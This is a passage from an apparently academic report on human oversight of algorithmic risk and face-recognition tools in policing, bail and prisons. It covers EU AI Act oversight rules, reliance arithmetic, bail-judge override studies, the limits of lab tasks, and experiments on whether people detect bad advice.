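The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, issued a joint opinion on the draft Act with the European Data Protection Board in 2021. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the opinion held that "qualified" human oversight could protect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier are less confident. After *SCHUFA*, whether the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies depends on how decisively the final decision rests on the score. An organisation could therefore meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Most criminal-law work by police and prisons falls under a separate directive with a similar rule,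 not the GDPR.

If Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, an agency could not lawfully use a high-risk system that people cannot oversee effectively. If Green is right about human oversight, this reading would rule out many of the same tools as Green's proposal. But Green would make the agency publish its evidence before adopting a tool, whereas a breach of Article 14 may be discovered only after an arrest, and someone would then have to prove it.

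Baum and Laux concede that nobody has settled how much risk reduction is enough. They also see a conflict when one person both makes the decision and oversees the system, as the detective does, because she is checking a process she is part of. They suggest that someone independent should look for patterns across many decisions, and that the software could flag where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

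Removing the person altogether would also remove one way to contest errors. If a prisoner's file contains another man's conviction, he can tell the psychologist, and she can correct the entry or set the rating aside. In-Mind cautions that a human reviewer makes decisions easier to contest only if she has the authority to change them. The ability to contest errors is a good argument against full automation, which Green does not propose, but a weaker one for having someone sign off every case, since a separate complaints body could also hear the prisoner and would start with a reason to suspect a mistake.

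### Errors under working conditions

Green's argument depends on operators failing to catch errors in their ordinary work, where they have other tasks and less time than study participants. He told the *Financial Times* in February 2025 that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He was discussing systems such as Gmail's spam filter, so the remark is not evidence about detectives or prison psychologists.

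Wilson and colleagues want researchers to survey and observe people who use AI at work to find out how often they override it. Override rates alone would not show whether oversight works, because a psychologist who never changes a rating may be signing without reading or may have found nothing to correct. Researchers would also have to establish which of the system's results were wrong, how many of those the operators stopped, and how many correct results they overturned. That is difficult in policing, where a false match that an officer has confirmed may stay hidden unless the suspect can show that he was somewhere else.

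## The case that people should follow accurate tools more often

Some economists and psychologists worry more about people overturning a tool's correct results than about people accepting its errors. If a risk tool predicts violence better than a prison psychologist does, each rating she changes is more likely to become wrong than right, unless she can tell which ratings are mistaken. On this view, relying too little on the tool is the more harmful error, and a rule that encourages her to use her own judgement could leave both prisoners and the public worse off.

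### The arithmetic of disagreement

Take a yes-or-no task in which a person is right with probability *h* and a machine with probability *a*. Assume that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The machine is the one who is right with probability *a*(1 − *h*), and the person with probability *h*(1 − *a*). When they disagree, the machine is therefore right with probability

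*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, with a very accurate machine and with one that is only slightly better than the person.

| | Person 58%, machine 95% | Person 65%, machine 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 428 | 440 |
| Machine right when they disagree | 399 (93%) | 245 (56%) |
| Person right when they disagree | 29 (7%) | 195 (44%) |
| Correct answers if the person never gives way | 580 | 650 |
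| Correct answers if the person always gives way | 950 | 700 |
| Correct answers if the person always knows who is right | 979 | 895 |

A person who always follows the first machine gets almost every answer that either of them could have got right. Knowing exactly when to overrule it would add only 29 correct answers. Always following the second machine adds 50 correct answers to the 650 she would get alone, but knowing exactly when to overrule it would add another 195. Always following the machine works well when it is much more accurate than the person, but her ability to tell good advice from bad matters much more when their accuracy is close.

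In practice, errors are seldom independent. Estévez Almenzar found that people and face recognition models tended to miss the same genuine matches. When more errors are shared, the cases where only the machine is right and the cases where only the person is right fall by the same number. If the machine is the more accurate of the two, it is then right in a larger share of their disagreements. If the person and the second machine were both wrong in 200 cases, instead of the 105 that independence implies, they would disagree 250 times and the machine would be right in 150 of them, or 60 per cent.

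These figures are averages over all cases, so they don't show whether a detective should follow the software when she has information it lacks, or when it has made a kind of error that people spot easily.

### Giving up on a tool that errs

People often follow accurate tools less than this arithmetic justifies. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. But even a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 independent cases. A user who drops it at the first mistake will probably drop it early, and then make more mistakes without it.

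Caution about algorithms is more reasonable when they have little advantage over people. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes a setting where people and a model forecast about equally well, and where too much confidence in the model could make forecasts worse. People who could tell when the model would help also tended to be better forecasters.

### Laypeople and COMPAS

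It is disputed whether reoffending tools are accurate enough, compared with people, to justify deferring to them. Dressel and Farid reported in 2018 that people without legal training predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, the American risk tool. *Psychological AI* treats this as a failure of the product, which uses more than 130 undisclosed variables yet predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. If a judge is as accurate as the tool, the formula gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of being right when they disagree, so she has no general reason to follow the tool.

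Lin and colleagues replied in 2020 that the parity depends on the conditions of the experiment. It disappeared when people received no feedback on their answers, and also when they were given richer case information. Both conditions are closer to a judge's ordinary work, because judges don't learn right after a decision whether the defendant will reoffend, and real case files contain much more than a short description.

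Lin's reply supports following a good statistical tool, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is good. It also doesn't show how such tools compare with professionals, who have experience that laypeople lack and can meet the person they are assessing. Studies of bail judges provide more direct evidence on professionals.

### Bail judges and their overrides

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' past decisions with those an algorithm would have made. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers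 found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

These results come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes the decisions, so they don't show what happens when a judge sees a recommendation and can reject it, which is the arrangement the AI Act provides for. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied that arrangement in a large mid-Atlantic US city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They examined a version of the city's risk tool that was in use from 2016 to early 2020.

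The tool added up points for factors such as age at first arrest and previous convictions. It gave the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release in most cases, often with regular check-ins. The judge also saw information that the tool didn't use, including details of the charges and sometimes a pretrial officer's warning about an aggravating factor.

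A judge may override a recommendation because she is stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers, which isn't a mistake in prediction. To exclude such differences in strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her choice of whom to release has led to two more cases of misconduct. If she had released those same 80, the method would have found no difference, even if she had overridden many recommendations.

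On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Good and bad judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar risk scores and recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, though that arrest had almost no bearing on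 the next defendant. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on the judges' reasons only suggestive.

They conclude that no single oversight policy suits everyone. Most of these judges would have done better to follow the tool strictly, but a rule forcing all of them to do so would have prevented the best judges from improving on it. In Europe, such a rule would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to disregard a recommendation. An authority could still show each official how her past overrides turned out. It would need outcomes from many cases, since even a good override will sometimes end badly.

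### Objections to the bail studies

Judges jailed some defendants whom the tool would have released, and nobody can observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. Both bail studies address this using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, which gives different judges similar defendants. A lenient judge's cases therefore provide evidence about people whom a strict judge would have jailed. Angelova and colleagues measured how misconduct among defendants with low scores changed from strict to lenient judges, then extended the trend to estimate misconduct if all of those defendants were released.

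The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on this step. If researchers assume nothing about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. It would be 0 per cent if every jailed defendant would have missed court or been arrested again, and 98 per cent if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible. Angelova and colleagues found similar results with several ways of extending the trend, including one that extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the remaining cases. That makes the finding fairly credible for this city, though it remains an estimate.

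Arrests are also an imperfect measure of reoffending, because some are wrongful and some offenders are never caught. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, a tool can score well on accuracy partly by predicting where they make arrests. A judge who allows for this and releases a man from that neighbourhood will seem mistaken if police later arrest him wrongfully. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes models that learn from convictions instead, so a person counts as a reoffender only after a court finds them guilty. This reduces the problem of wrongful arrests but still misses crimes that nobody detects or proves.

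Angelova and colleagues counted new arrests, but they found similar results when they counted only missed court dates. This is probably their best answer to the objection that arrests depend on where the police patrol, because missed court dates depend on that much less. The results were also similar for violent offences alone and for a measure that weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

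Judges may also have aims other than accurate prediction. One might release a mother to look after her children, knowing that the risk is slightly higher. Kleinberg and colleagues allowed for judges who care especially about violent crime or racial inequality, and still found large potential gains. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge with other aims departs from her legal task even if she predicts well. The study's results were similar across defendants of different races, ages and education levels and across charges of different severity, which is evidence against the idea that sympathy for certain groups explains the overrides.

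This answer doesn't carry over to many other decisions. Angelova and colleagues point out that judges may have several aims when they sentence somebody, and that tools often predict outcomes relevant to only some of them. The psychologist in the Catalan prison may think temporary leave would help a prisoner rebuild his life with his family. If a tool predicts violence better than she does, she has a reason to accept its estimate of the risk. But she still has to decide whether the benefit of leave is worth that risk, and the tool is no better than she is at judging that.

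### Following more advice and making better decisions

An agency persuaded by the bail studies might tell its staff to follow the tool more often. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically when this would improve yes-or-no decisions. The same amount of reliance can produce very good or very bad decisions. Suppose a tool is right in 70 of 100 cases and a user follows it 70 times. If she follows every correct recommendation and rejects every wrong one, she makes 100 correct decisions. If she instead overrides 30 correct recommendations, she makes only 40.

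A user who can't tell good recommendations from bad would make about 58 correct decisions. For her, following the tool more often does help. If she follows a share *A* of the recommendations from a tool with accuracy *a*, her expected accuracy is

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*A*.

For any tool that is right more than half the time, her expected accuracy rises steadily with *A* and reaches *a* when she follows every recommendation. She can expect to beat the tool only if she recognises some of its mistakes and follows it often enough. With a tool that is 70 per cent accurate, nobody who follows 40 per cent of the recommendations or fewer can do better than the tool, however well they choose which to follow. With a tool that is 90 per cent accurate, the limit is 80 per cent.

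Users can reach the same accuracy while relying on a tool in very different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow a random half of the 70 per cent tool's recommendations, and so make 50 correct decisions in 100. With one kind of explanation on the screen, they follow only 30 recommendations, all of them correct. They catch all 30 of the tool's mistakes but also reject 40 correct recommendations. With another kind of explanation, they follow 90 recommendations and reject 10 correct ones, so they catch none of the mistakes. In both cases they make 60 correct decisions. The difference would matter a great deal to a police force if the tool's mistakes were false matches that could lead to arrests.

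Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two ways users lose accuracy. They count reliance only when the person's own answer differs from the machine's. They compare each person with an ideal user who knows, from the available information, which of the two answers is more likely to be right. Users may follow the machine too often or too seldom overall, which the paper calls reliance loss. They may also follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases, which is discrimination loss.

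They applied this to earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal user gained little from consulting the human answers. In another, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of about their own ability. They followed it too often, but this barely hurt their performance. They fell short of the ideal mostly because they misjudged which of its answers to accept, so advice to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

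Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who had the tool's advice estimated the probability of arrest better than people without it, but their yes-or-no predictions were only about as good as unaided ones. Advice can therefore improve people's estimates of risk without improving the decisions they base on those estimates.

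## The case that findings from artificial tasks do not carry over

Much of the evidence for the three views discussed so far comes from tasks that no official performs at work. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues had people sort distorted pictures of dogs and trucks, and Guo and colleagues reanalysed experiments with fake hotel reviews and law school admission questions. A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that they apply to a detective deciding whether to have a man arrested. If people rely on software differently when someone's liberty is at stake, these experiments are weak evidence both for and against human oversight.

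An artificial task is an experimental task that is fictitious or has no real field of application. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 80 papers on how people make decisions with help from AI. In some of the experiments, participants chose medicines for aliens, counted jellybeans or predicted how long it would take to read a news story. The label is loose, because Lai and colleagues also apply it to predicting which water pipes will fail, which water companies need to know.

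Researchers choose such tasks because they can control them. They know the right answer, since they filled the jar themselves, and they can decide how often and when the software errs. A participant can make dozens of decisions in one sitting. Anyone can take part, so researchers don't need to recruit judges or police officers, and wrong advice harms nobody.

Ethics and law are part of the decision to arrest somebody or keep them in prison, and may affect how far people rely on the software. Artificial tasks are neutral and leave both out. Estévez Almenzar sees this neutrality as a further benefit because it lets researchers study decisions separately from ethics and morals. Artificial tasks also leave out the rest of the job, such as other evidence, colleagues, a queue of unfinished cases and the possibility of a complaint.

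### Jellybeans, glasses and defective parts

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, studied how the speed of an algorithm's advice affects people estimating a number of jellybeans. According to Estévez Almenzar's summary, fast advice tended to make people more confident when the algorithm was accurate. Slow advice made them think harder, especially when the algorithm was inaccurate. Park and colleagues name parole as a decision where slowing the software down might make sense.

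A delay that helps people think about a picture of a jar of jellybeans may not help a parole official think about a prisoner. Someone looking at the jar has little else to do during the delay, whereas the official can answer an email. She may also have spent an hour on the prisoner's file already, so a few more seconds might not make her any more thoughtful. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) reports that people trust an algorithm's predictions less when they arrive slowly. People seem to think prediction is difficult for humans but easy for algorithms, so they don't take a slow answer from software as a sign of careful work. A slow risk tool could therefore make an official distrust good advice, though it could also make her think harder about bad advice.

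In a second experiment that Estévez Almenzar reviews, Yu and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict whether a glass would break, with a system's help. Participants took about 30 trials to adjust how much they relied on the system, based on how they saw it perform. Their earliest experiences had an especially lasting influence.

Thirty trials fit into one laboratory session, but a prison psychologist might need years to collect thirty outcomes. If a service counts violent reoffending over two years, she has to wait until two years after the man's release for a definite outcome in her first case. If one released man in ten reoffends violently, thirty outcomes will include only about three such cases, too few to judge whether the tool recognises dangerous people. The finding therefore shows how quickly people can adapt when they learn the outcomes quickly, but it gives little reason to expect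 the psychologist's reliance to settle at a sensible level.

Bansal and colleagues (2019) had people judge whether objects were defective, with help from a system they gradually learned to understand. The researchers found that an update could improve the system and still make the human-machine team less accurate. To take an invented example, suppose a tool inspects 100 parts and misjudges all 20 of the round ones. A user who has learned this reverses its answer on every round part and gets all 100 right. An update then corrects the tool's judgement of round parts but makes it wrong about 10 square ones, so it makes 10 errors instead of 20. If the user still reverses every answer on round parts, she gets those 20 wrong, accepts the 10 new errors, and gets only 70 parts right.

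If a detective has learned where her force's face recognition software fails, replacing the software could likewise make that knowledge outdated. People in the defect task gained such knowledge from repeated feedback, and a detective who seldom finds out which matches were wrong may not have it.

### What changes with the task

Lai and colleagues list risk among the properties of a task that limit how far its results generalise. They cite Jacovi and colleagues, who argue that researchers can study trust only where people are vulnerable to a bad outcome, and a wrong jellybean count harms nobody. Lai and colleagues warn that findings about reliance, in particular, may not hold when the risk is higher.

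Tasks also differ in the expertise they require. Anybody can guess the contents of a jar, but reading a scan for cancer takes years of training. For practical reasons, researchers often give expert tasks to online workers, and it is unclear whether the results apply to judges or doctors. Lai and colleagues add that knowing the subject is different from knowing about AI. A psychologist who understands violent men may still not know what a risk score of 0.3 means.

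Another limit is that real decisions can require subjective judgement. Researchers can measure accuracy only if a task has a correct answer, and most of the experiments in the survey use such tasks. An experiment that scores only the psychologist's prediction of violence therefore does not measure her judgement of whether temporary leave is worth the risk.

Lai and colleagues also distinguish tasks by where the correct answers come from. In some, such as deciding whether a picture shows a horse, people supply the answers and the software imitates their judgement. People hardly need help with these tasks, and many of their errors may be lapses of attention. In others, such as predicting reoffending, the answer depends on events rather than anyone's judgement, and the software may find patterns that people cannot see. Users then have to work out whether a surprising pattern is real. Face matching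 does not fit neatly into either group, because its answers do not come from human judgement, yet people have practised recognising faces all their lives.

These are arguments for caution. Lai and colleagues compared study designs and did not measure how much a result changes when the task changes.

### Different results from the same photographs

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, measured the effect of changing what people had to do with the same material. Participants recruited online saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. It explained its judgements either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

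In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. Researchers call this a proxy task and often use it to test whether an explanation helps people understand a system. In another experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Some worked alone or saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

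People's preferences reversed between the two experiments. In the proxy task, 62 per cent preferred the AI that showed similar meals, and 58 per cent trusted it more. When people made the decision themselves, 63 per cent preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65 per cent trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, participants still gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time if they saw similar meals, compared with 48 per cent if they saw ingredients. A developer who went by users' trust after the decision task would therefore have chosen the worse explanation, while one who relied on the proxy task would have chosen the safer one without learning that users preferred the other.

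Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict what it will decide, but when they only have to judge a meal, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did so when the explanation was a list, which took more work to assess. In a third study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while talking through their thoughts. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking aloud may have made them pay more attention. Eleven people are too few to settle this, but the result is a reason to be careful with any study that asks officials to explain their thinking as they work.

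Buçinca and colleagues showed that some findings do not carry over between two low-risk tasks that use the same photographs of food. Even in the more realistic experiment, online workers earned five dollars for about ten minutes of work. It would be surprising if findings about decisions on meals carried over unchanged to decisions on arrests, though these experiments cannot show in which direction the results would change.

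### Why reliance may differ at work

To predict whether people will rely on advice more or less in real decisions than in artificial tasks, we need to explain why they check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh, not always consciously, the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In one experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for a correct one.

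A simple inequality captures much of this idea. A reviewer checks the advice if

*e* × *d* × *v* > *c*,

where *e* is the chance, as she sees it, that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *v* is what avoiding the error is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of checking in time and effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not write it this way, and their evidence comes from mazes, so anyone who applies it to police work is assuming that the mechanism carries over even if the percentages do not. It still helps to show which features of a real job should matter, and how.

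**Stakes for a third person.** Participants in the maze experiment received the bonus themselves. If the detective confirms a false match, somebody else spends the night in a cell, so her motivation to avoid the error depends on how much she cares about him. If she cares a great deal, she will check more than a participant would and rely on the software less. Estévez Almenzar cites interview-style evidence for this from Kim and colleagues (2023), whose participants judged AI more critically and wanted more verification when they considered high-stakes scenarios. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and people may be less careful at the end of a real shift. Estévez Almenzar also warns that handing decisions to machines in policing and immigration can create psychological detachment. The detective may find it easier to disregard a man she sees only as a photograph on a list.

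**Accountability.** A reviewer who has to answer for mistakes has a personal stake in the result. Whether this makes her rely on the tool more or less depends on which mistakes her superiors can see. If the psychologist lowers a high rating and the man then hurts somebody, they can see from the file that she overruled the software. If she leaves the rating alone and he stays in prison needlessly, probably nobody will find out. Fear of blame would therefore lead her to accept high ratings and raise low ones. If her superiors instead required written reasons for every rating, including those she accepted, agreeing with the tool would no longer save her work, and she might rely on it less.

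**Professional knowledge.** An experienced official should be better at finding errors and need less effort to find them, which raises *d* and lowers *c*. She may also have a firm opinion before she sees the advice. Both suggest that she would rely on it less than a layperson would. Schaffer and colleagues (2019), as reported in Estévez Almenzar's review, found that people who said they knew a task well trusted the system more but relied on it less. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that mental health practitioners who considered themselves highly experienced were more sceptical of AI output that contradicted them. But relying less on advice does not necessarily mean making fewer mistakes. Van Berkel and colleagues (2024) studied people who interpreted data displays and found that expertise affected their confidence more than their accuracy.

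**Delayed or missing ground truth.** People who never learn the right answer cannot correct their estimate of how often the software errs, so their first impressions may leave them relying on it too much or too little. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who first saw a system do well trusted it too much and made more errors, while people who first saw it fail relied on it more carefully. A detective with no feedback might keep trusting a system that impressed her at a demonstration. The lack of feedback could also help keep a good tool in use, since people who never see its mistakes have less reason to abandon it in the way Dietvorst and colleagues described.

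**Moral judgement.** Several of the studies Estévez Almenzar reviews found that people avoid relying on machines for moral decisions, which include many legal and medical ones. These findings predict that an official will rely on software less when deciding on somebody's liberty than when counting jellybeans in an experiment. But Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that software influences people more when a task seems objective, and a risk score can make a moral decision look like a measurement. A psychologist who would never let software decide on a prisoner's leave might still accept its estimate of his risk, which could then largely determine the decision. However, Logg and colleagues (2019) found cases in which the objectivity of the task made little difference.

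Researchers often make errors common in their experiments, because they can't study how people respond to mistakes that hardly ever occur. The AI that judged meals was wrong one time in four. If a face recognition system is wrong once in 100 cases, a check is 25 times less likely to find an error. Other things being equal, the check is as worthwhile only if the error matters 25 times as much or checking takes a twenty-fifth of the effort. On this reasoning, reviewers would rely on AI more at work than in the laboratory, and would have largely stopped checking by the time an error occurs.

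For reoffending, the prediction can be the opposite. In the invented example of 1,000 prisoners near the start of this report, 79 per cent of the men the tool flagged did not reoffend violently. A psychologist who learned this might start to ignore the tool's warnings, even though it ranked people usefully.

When a queue is long, each minute spent checking delays more cases, which favours reliance on the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a high mental workload led people to rely too much on AI, and that explanations did not prevent this. Huegli and colleagues (2023) found that airport baggage screeners depended too heavily on automated detection when the images were difficult, and missed items as a result. But Monroe and Vangsness (2022) found that stress made people less willing to trust an automated navigation system, particularly when it tried to recover from its own mistakes.

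Reliance may also change with experience. A participant in an experiment may see 24 meals, but an officer may use the same software for years. A long run of correct results could make her complacent, and one notorious false match could make her whole unit distrust the software. Few experiments last long enough to detect such changes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes how reliance develops over time as under-explored.

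These influences work in opposite directions, so researchers cannot apply one standard correction to laboratory results to account for real life. The balance may well differ between the two women in the opening cases. The detective has many searches to finish and software that is rarely wrong, so she may rely on it more than a participant in an experiment would. The psychologist has known the prisoner for two years and has to decide what risk is acceptable, so she may rely on her tool less. These guesses also depend on how the women's employers assign blame, which researchers cannot learn from an experiment on jellybeans.

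### What studies of professionals add

A defender of laboratory work can reply that artificial tasks are meant to show whether a mechanism exists, such as a tendency to follow wrong advice, not to predict how many false matches a detective will accept. Researchers then look for the same mechanism elsewhere. If professionals show the same tendency on tasks they know, at least part of the finding carries over.

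Estévez Almenzar describes work by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from AI, but relied on it anyway. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced readers of mammograms, the X-ray images used to detect breast cancer, were especially likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. Highly experienced readers did so less often, but were still affected. Keding and Meissner (2021) found that AI support made senior executives more confident in investment decisions and led them to overestimate its reliability.

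Other studies of officials are less alarming. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in public-sector decisions and found no general pattern of officials blindly following algorithms. Selten and colleagues (2023) found that police officers followed AI recommendations mainly when these agreed with their own professional intuition. Such an officer will resist some wrong advice, but will seldom accept advice that would correct her own mistakes.

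So professional training doesn't eliminate overreliance, which weakens the broadest version of the sceptic's argument. The narrower version still holds, because the amount of overreliance varied with experience and the kind of work. We can't estimate the amount in a police unit from a radiology study any more than from a maze experiment. Radiologists can also learn from a biopsy or a later scan whether a diagnosis was right, while prison psychologists often lack such feedback.

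### Three kinds of realism

An experiment can be realistic in its subject matter, its participants and the consequences of their decisions. Using photographs of faces or the files of real prisoners makes only the subject matter realistic. When online workers read prisoners' files, the participants are not psychologists who do such work for a living, and their answers do not affect whether any prisoner is released.

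The table compares four studies by how closely they resemble police, court or prison work.

| Study | Subject matter | Participants | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | No | No | A bonus for the participant |
| Estévez Almenzar, reoffending | Yes | No | No |
| Towler and colleagues, forensic examiners' face tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Angelova and colleagues, bail decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

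An experiment's subject matter can be more or less realistic. Lai and colleagues found that experimenters defined the prediction of reoffending in several ways. Some asked whether a person would be rearrested within two years, some counted only violent crimes, and some asked for a probability in steps of 10 per cent. These outcomes are not equally common, so the same participant could look too trusting in one version and too sceptical in another. Researchers also tend to choose tasks with easily obtained data, which helps to explain why so many study American defendants. Many experiments on high-risk subjects have participants and consequences that do not match the subject, which worries Lai and colleagues.

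The choice of participants has changed little since that survey. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of the 22 used laypeople or online workers, and in nearly half, the task was unrelated to anything the participants knew about. Estévez Almenzar also used non-experts, which let her recruit enough people to compare many conditions, but she acknowledges that this made her experiments less realistic.

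Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Simulation lets researchers choose which answers are wrong, but the errors they invent may differ from those a working system makes. Estévez Almenzar's comparison of errors showed that working face recognition models confused people whom hardly any human would mix up. A researcher who simulated false matches by pairing men who look alike would miss such errors and underestimate how many of the software's mistakes reviewers catch.

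Twenty of the 22 experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, though some experiments used more than one procedure. The detective's work does not include giving an answer before seeing the advice, so even an experiment with real detectives could give misleading results if it required them to do so.

Researchers can get realistic subject matter from old files and realistic participants by paying professionals. Realistic consequences are harder to get, because researchers may not deliberately give a police force bad advice to see how it affects arrests. Estévez Almenzar could test a system that was wrong in about 95 per cent of cases only because no suspect's or prisoner's liberty depended on it. Real decisions have consequences, but researchers who study records of them cannot control the software's errors and often cannot know the right answer. Angelova and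 colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, whereas researchers who ask people to guess the number of jellybeans in a jar can count them.

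## Can people tell good advice from bad? Experiments in both domains

*Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) tested whether people recognise bad advice about photographs of faces. The fifth chapter of Estévez Almenzar's thesis extended the experiments to violent reoffending. Some participants had software that was nearly always right, while others had software that was right half the time or nearly always wrong. All of them had to work out for themselves how accurate their software was.

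### How the experiments worked

Estévez Almenzar recruited participants in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person judged either 30 pairs of faces or 15 profiles of prisoners, and earned 1.07 euros for about ten minutes' work. Anyone who got more than 80 per cent right earned 30 per cent extra. Each case had three steps:

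1. The participant gave an answer. For faces, the question was whether the photographs showed the same person, and the options were "No", "Probably not", "Probably yes" and "Yes". For profiles, participants estimated the probability that the person would be arrested for a new violent crime within two years. They chose one of five bands, from under 5 per cent to over 85 per cent.
2. The software's suggestion appeared, along with its similarity score or estimated probability.
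3. The participant kept the answer or changed it.

A control group could also change their answers but saw no suggestions. The other groups had software that was right 95, 50 or 5 per cent of the time. With two tasks and two levels of difficulty, this made 16 groups of 20 people. Participants did not see the correct answers, so they could judge the software only by comparing its suggestions with their own opinions.

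Estévez Almenzar simulated all the software from an accurate model. She produced wrong suggestions by replacing the model's score *p* with 1 − *p*, so that 0.9 became 0.1. The best software was right about 95 per cent of the time, so it must have been wrong about one or two of the 30 pairs, or one of the 15 profiles. She calls the version that was right only 5 per cent of the time the "misleading machine", and imagines that a faulty installation or an attacker could produce one. A participant who realised it was usually wrong could have got nearly everything right by reversing every suggestion.

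She based the difficulty levels on earlier participants' answers. For the hard face pairs, the average answer had been at or close to "Not sure", and at least one of the three people who judged each pair had been wrong. People had also been unsure about the easy pairs but had made few mistakes. She left out pairs that hardly anyone could confuse, so the easy pairs were easy only compared with the hard ones. The control group got 67 per cent of the easy pairs right and 57 per cent of the hard ones.

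The profiles were partly synthetic. Portela and colleagues had generated 90 of them in 2024 from the anonymised records of 597 people who had served prison sentences. Each profile listed the 23 items from RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. Estévez Almenzar had five people rate each profile and classed it as hard if the average rating was near the middle band and at least three raters were wrong, or as easy if the average was far from the middle band and at most two were wrong.

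### Measuring influence

A participant's accuracy changes only if she crosses the line between yes and no. To capture smaller shifts as well, Estévez-Almenzar and her co-authors calculated an influence factor, which measures how far a person moved towards the software's suggestion. For faces, they numbered the answers −2, −1, 1 and 2, from "No" to "Yes", and put the software's score on the same scale with *m* = −2 + 4*p*. If *r*₁ is the first answer and *r*₂ the final one, the influence factor is

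(*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (*m* − *r*₁)

whenever the suggestion is at least 1 away from the first answer.

Suppose a participant answers "Probably not" (−1) and the software reports a similarity of 0.95, which gives *m* = 1.8. She then changes her answer to "Probably yes" (1). The influence factor is 2 / 2.8 = 0.71, so she has moved 71 per cent of the way to the suggestion. The factor would have been 0 if she had kept her answer and −0.36 if she had changed it to "No".

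When the suggestion is less than 1 away from the first answer, the formula counts it as agreement. Any change then counts as a move away from the advice, and the influence factor is minus the size of the change.

This rule can give misleading results for the profiles. The five bands count as 1 to 5, but the software's probability is converted to a scale from 0 to 5, on which the fourth band (50 to 85 per cent) covers the values from 3 to 4. Suppose a participant chooses the third band, the software estimates 60 per cent and suggests the fourth, and she moves up to it. The estimate has a value of 3.29, only 0.29 from her first answer of 3, so the formula gives an influence of −1 even though she followed the suggestion exactly. Following a suggestion to move down one band would have given a positive value.

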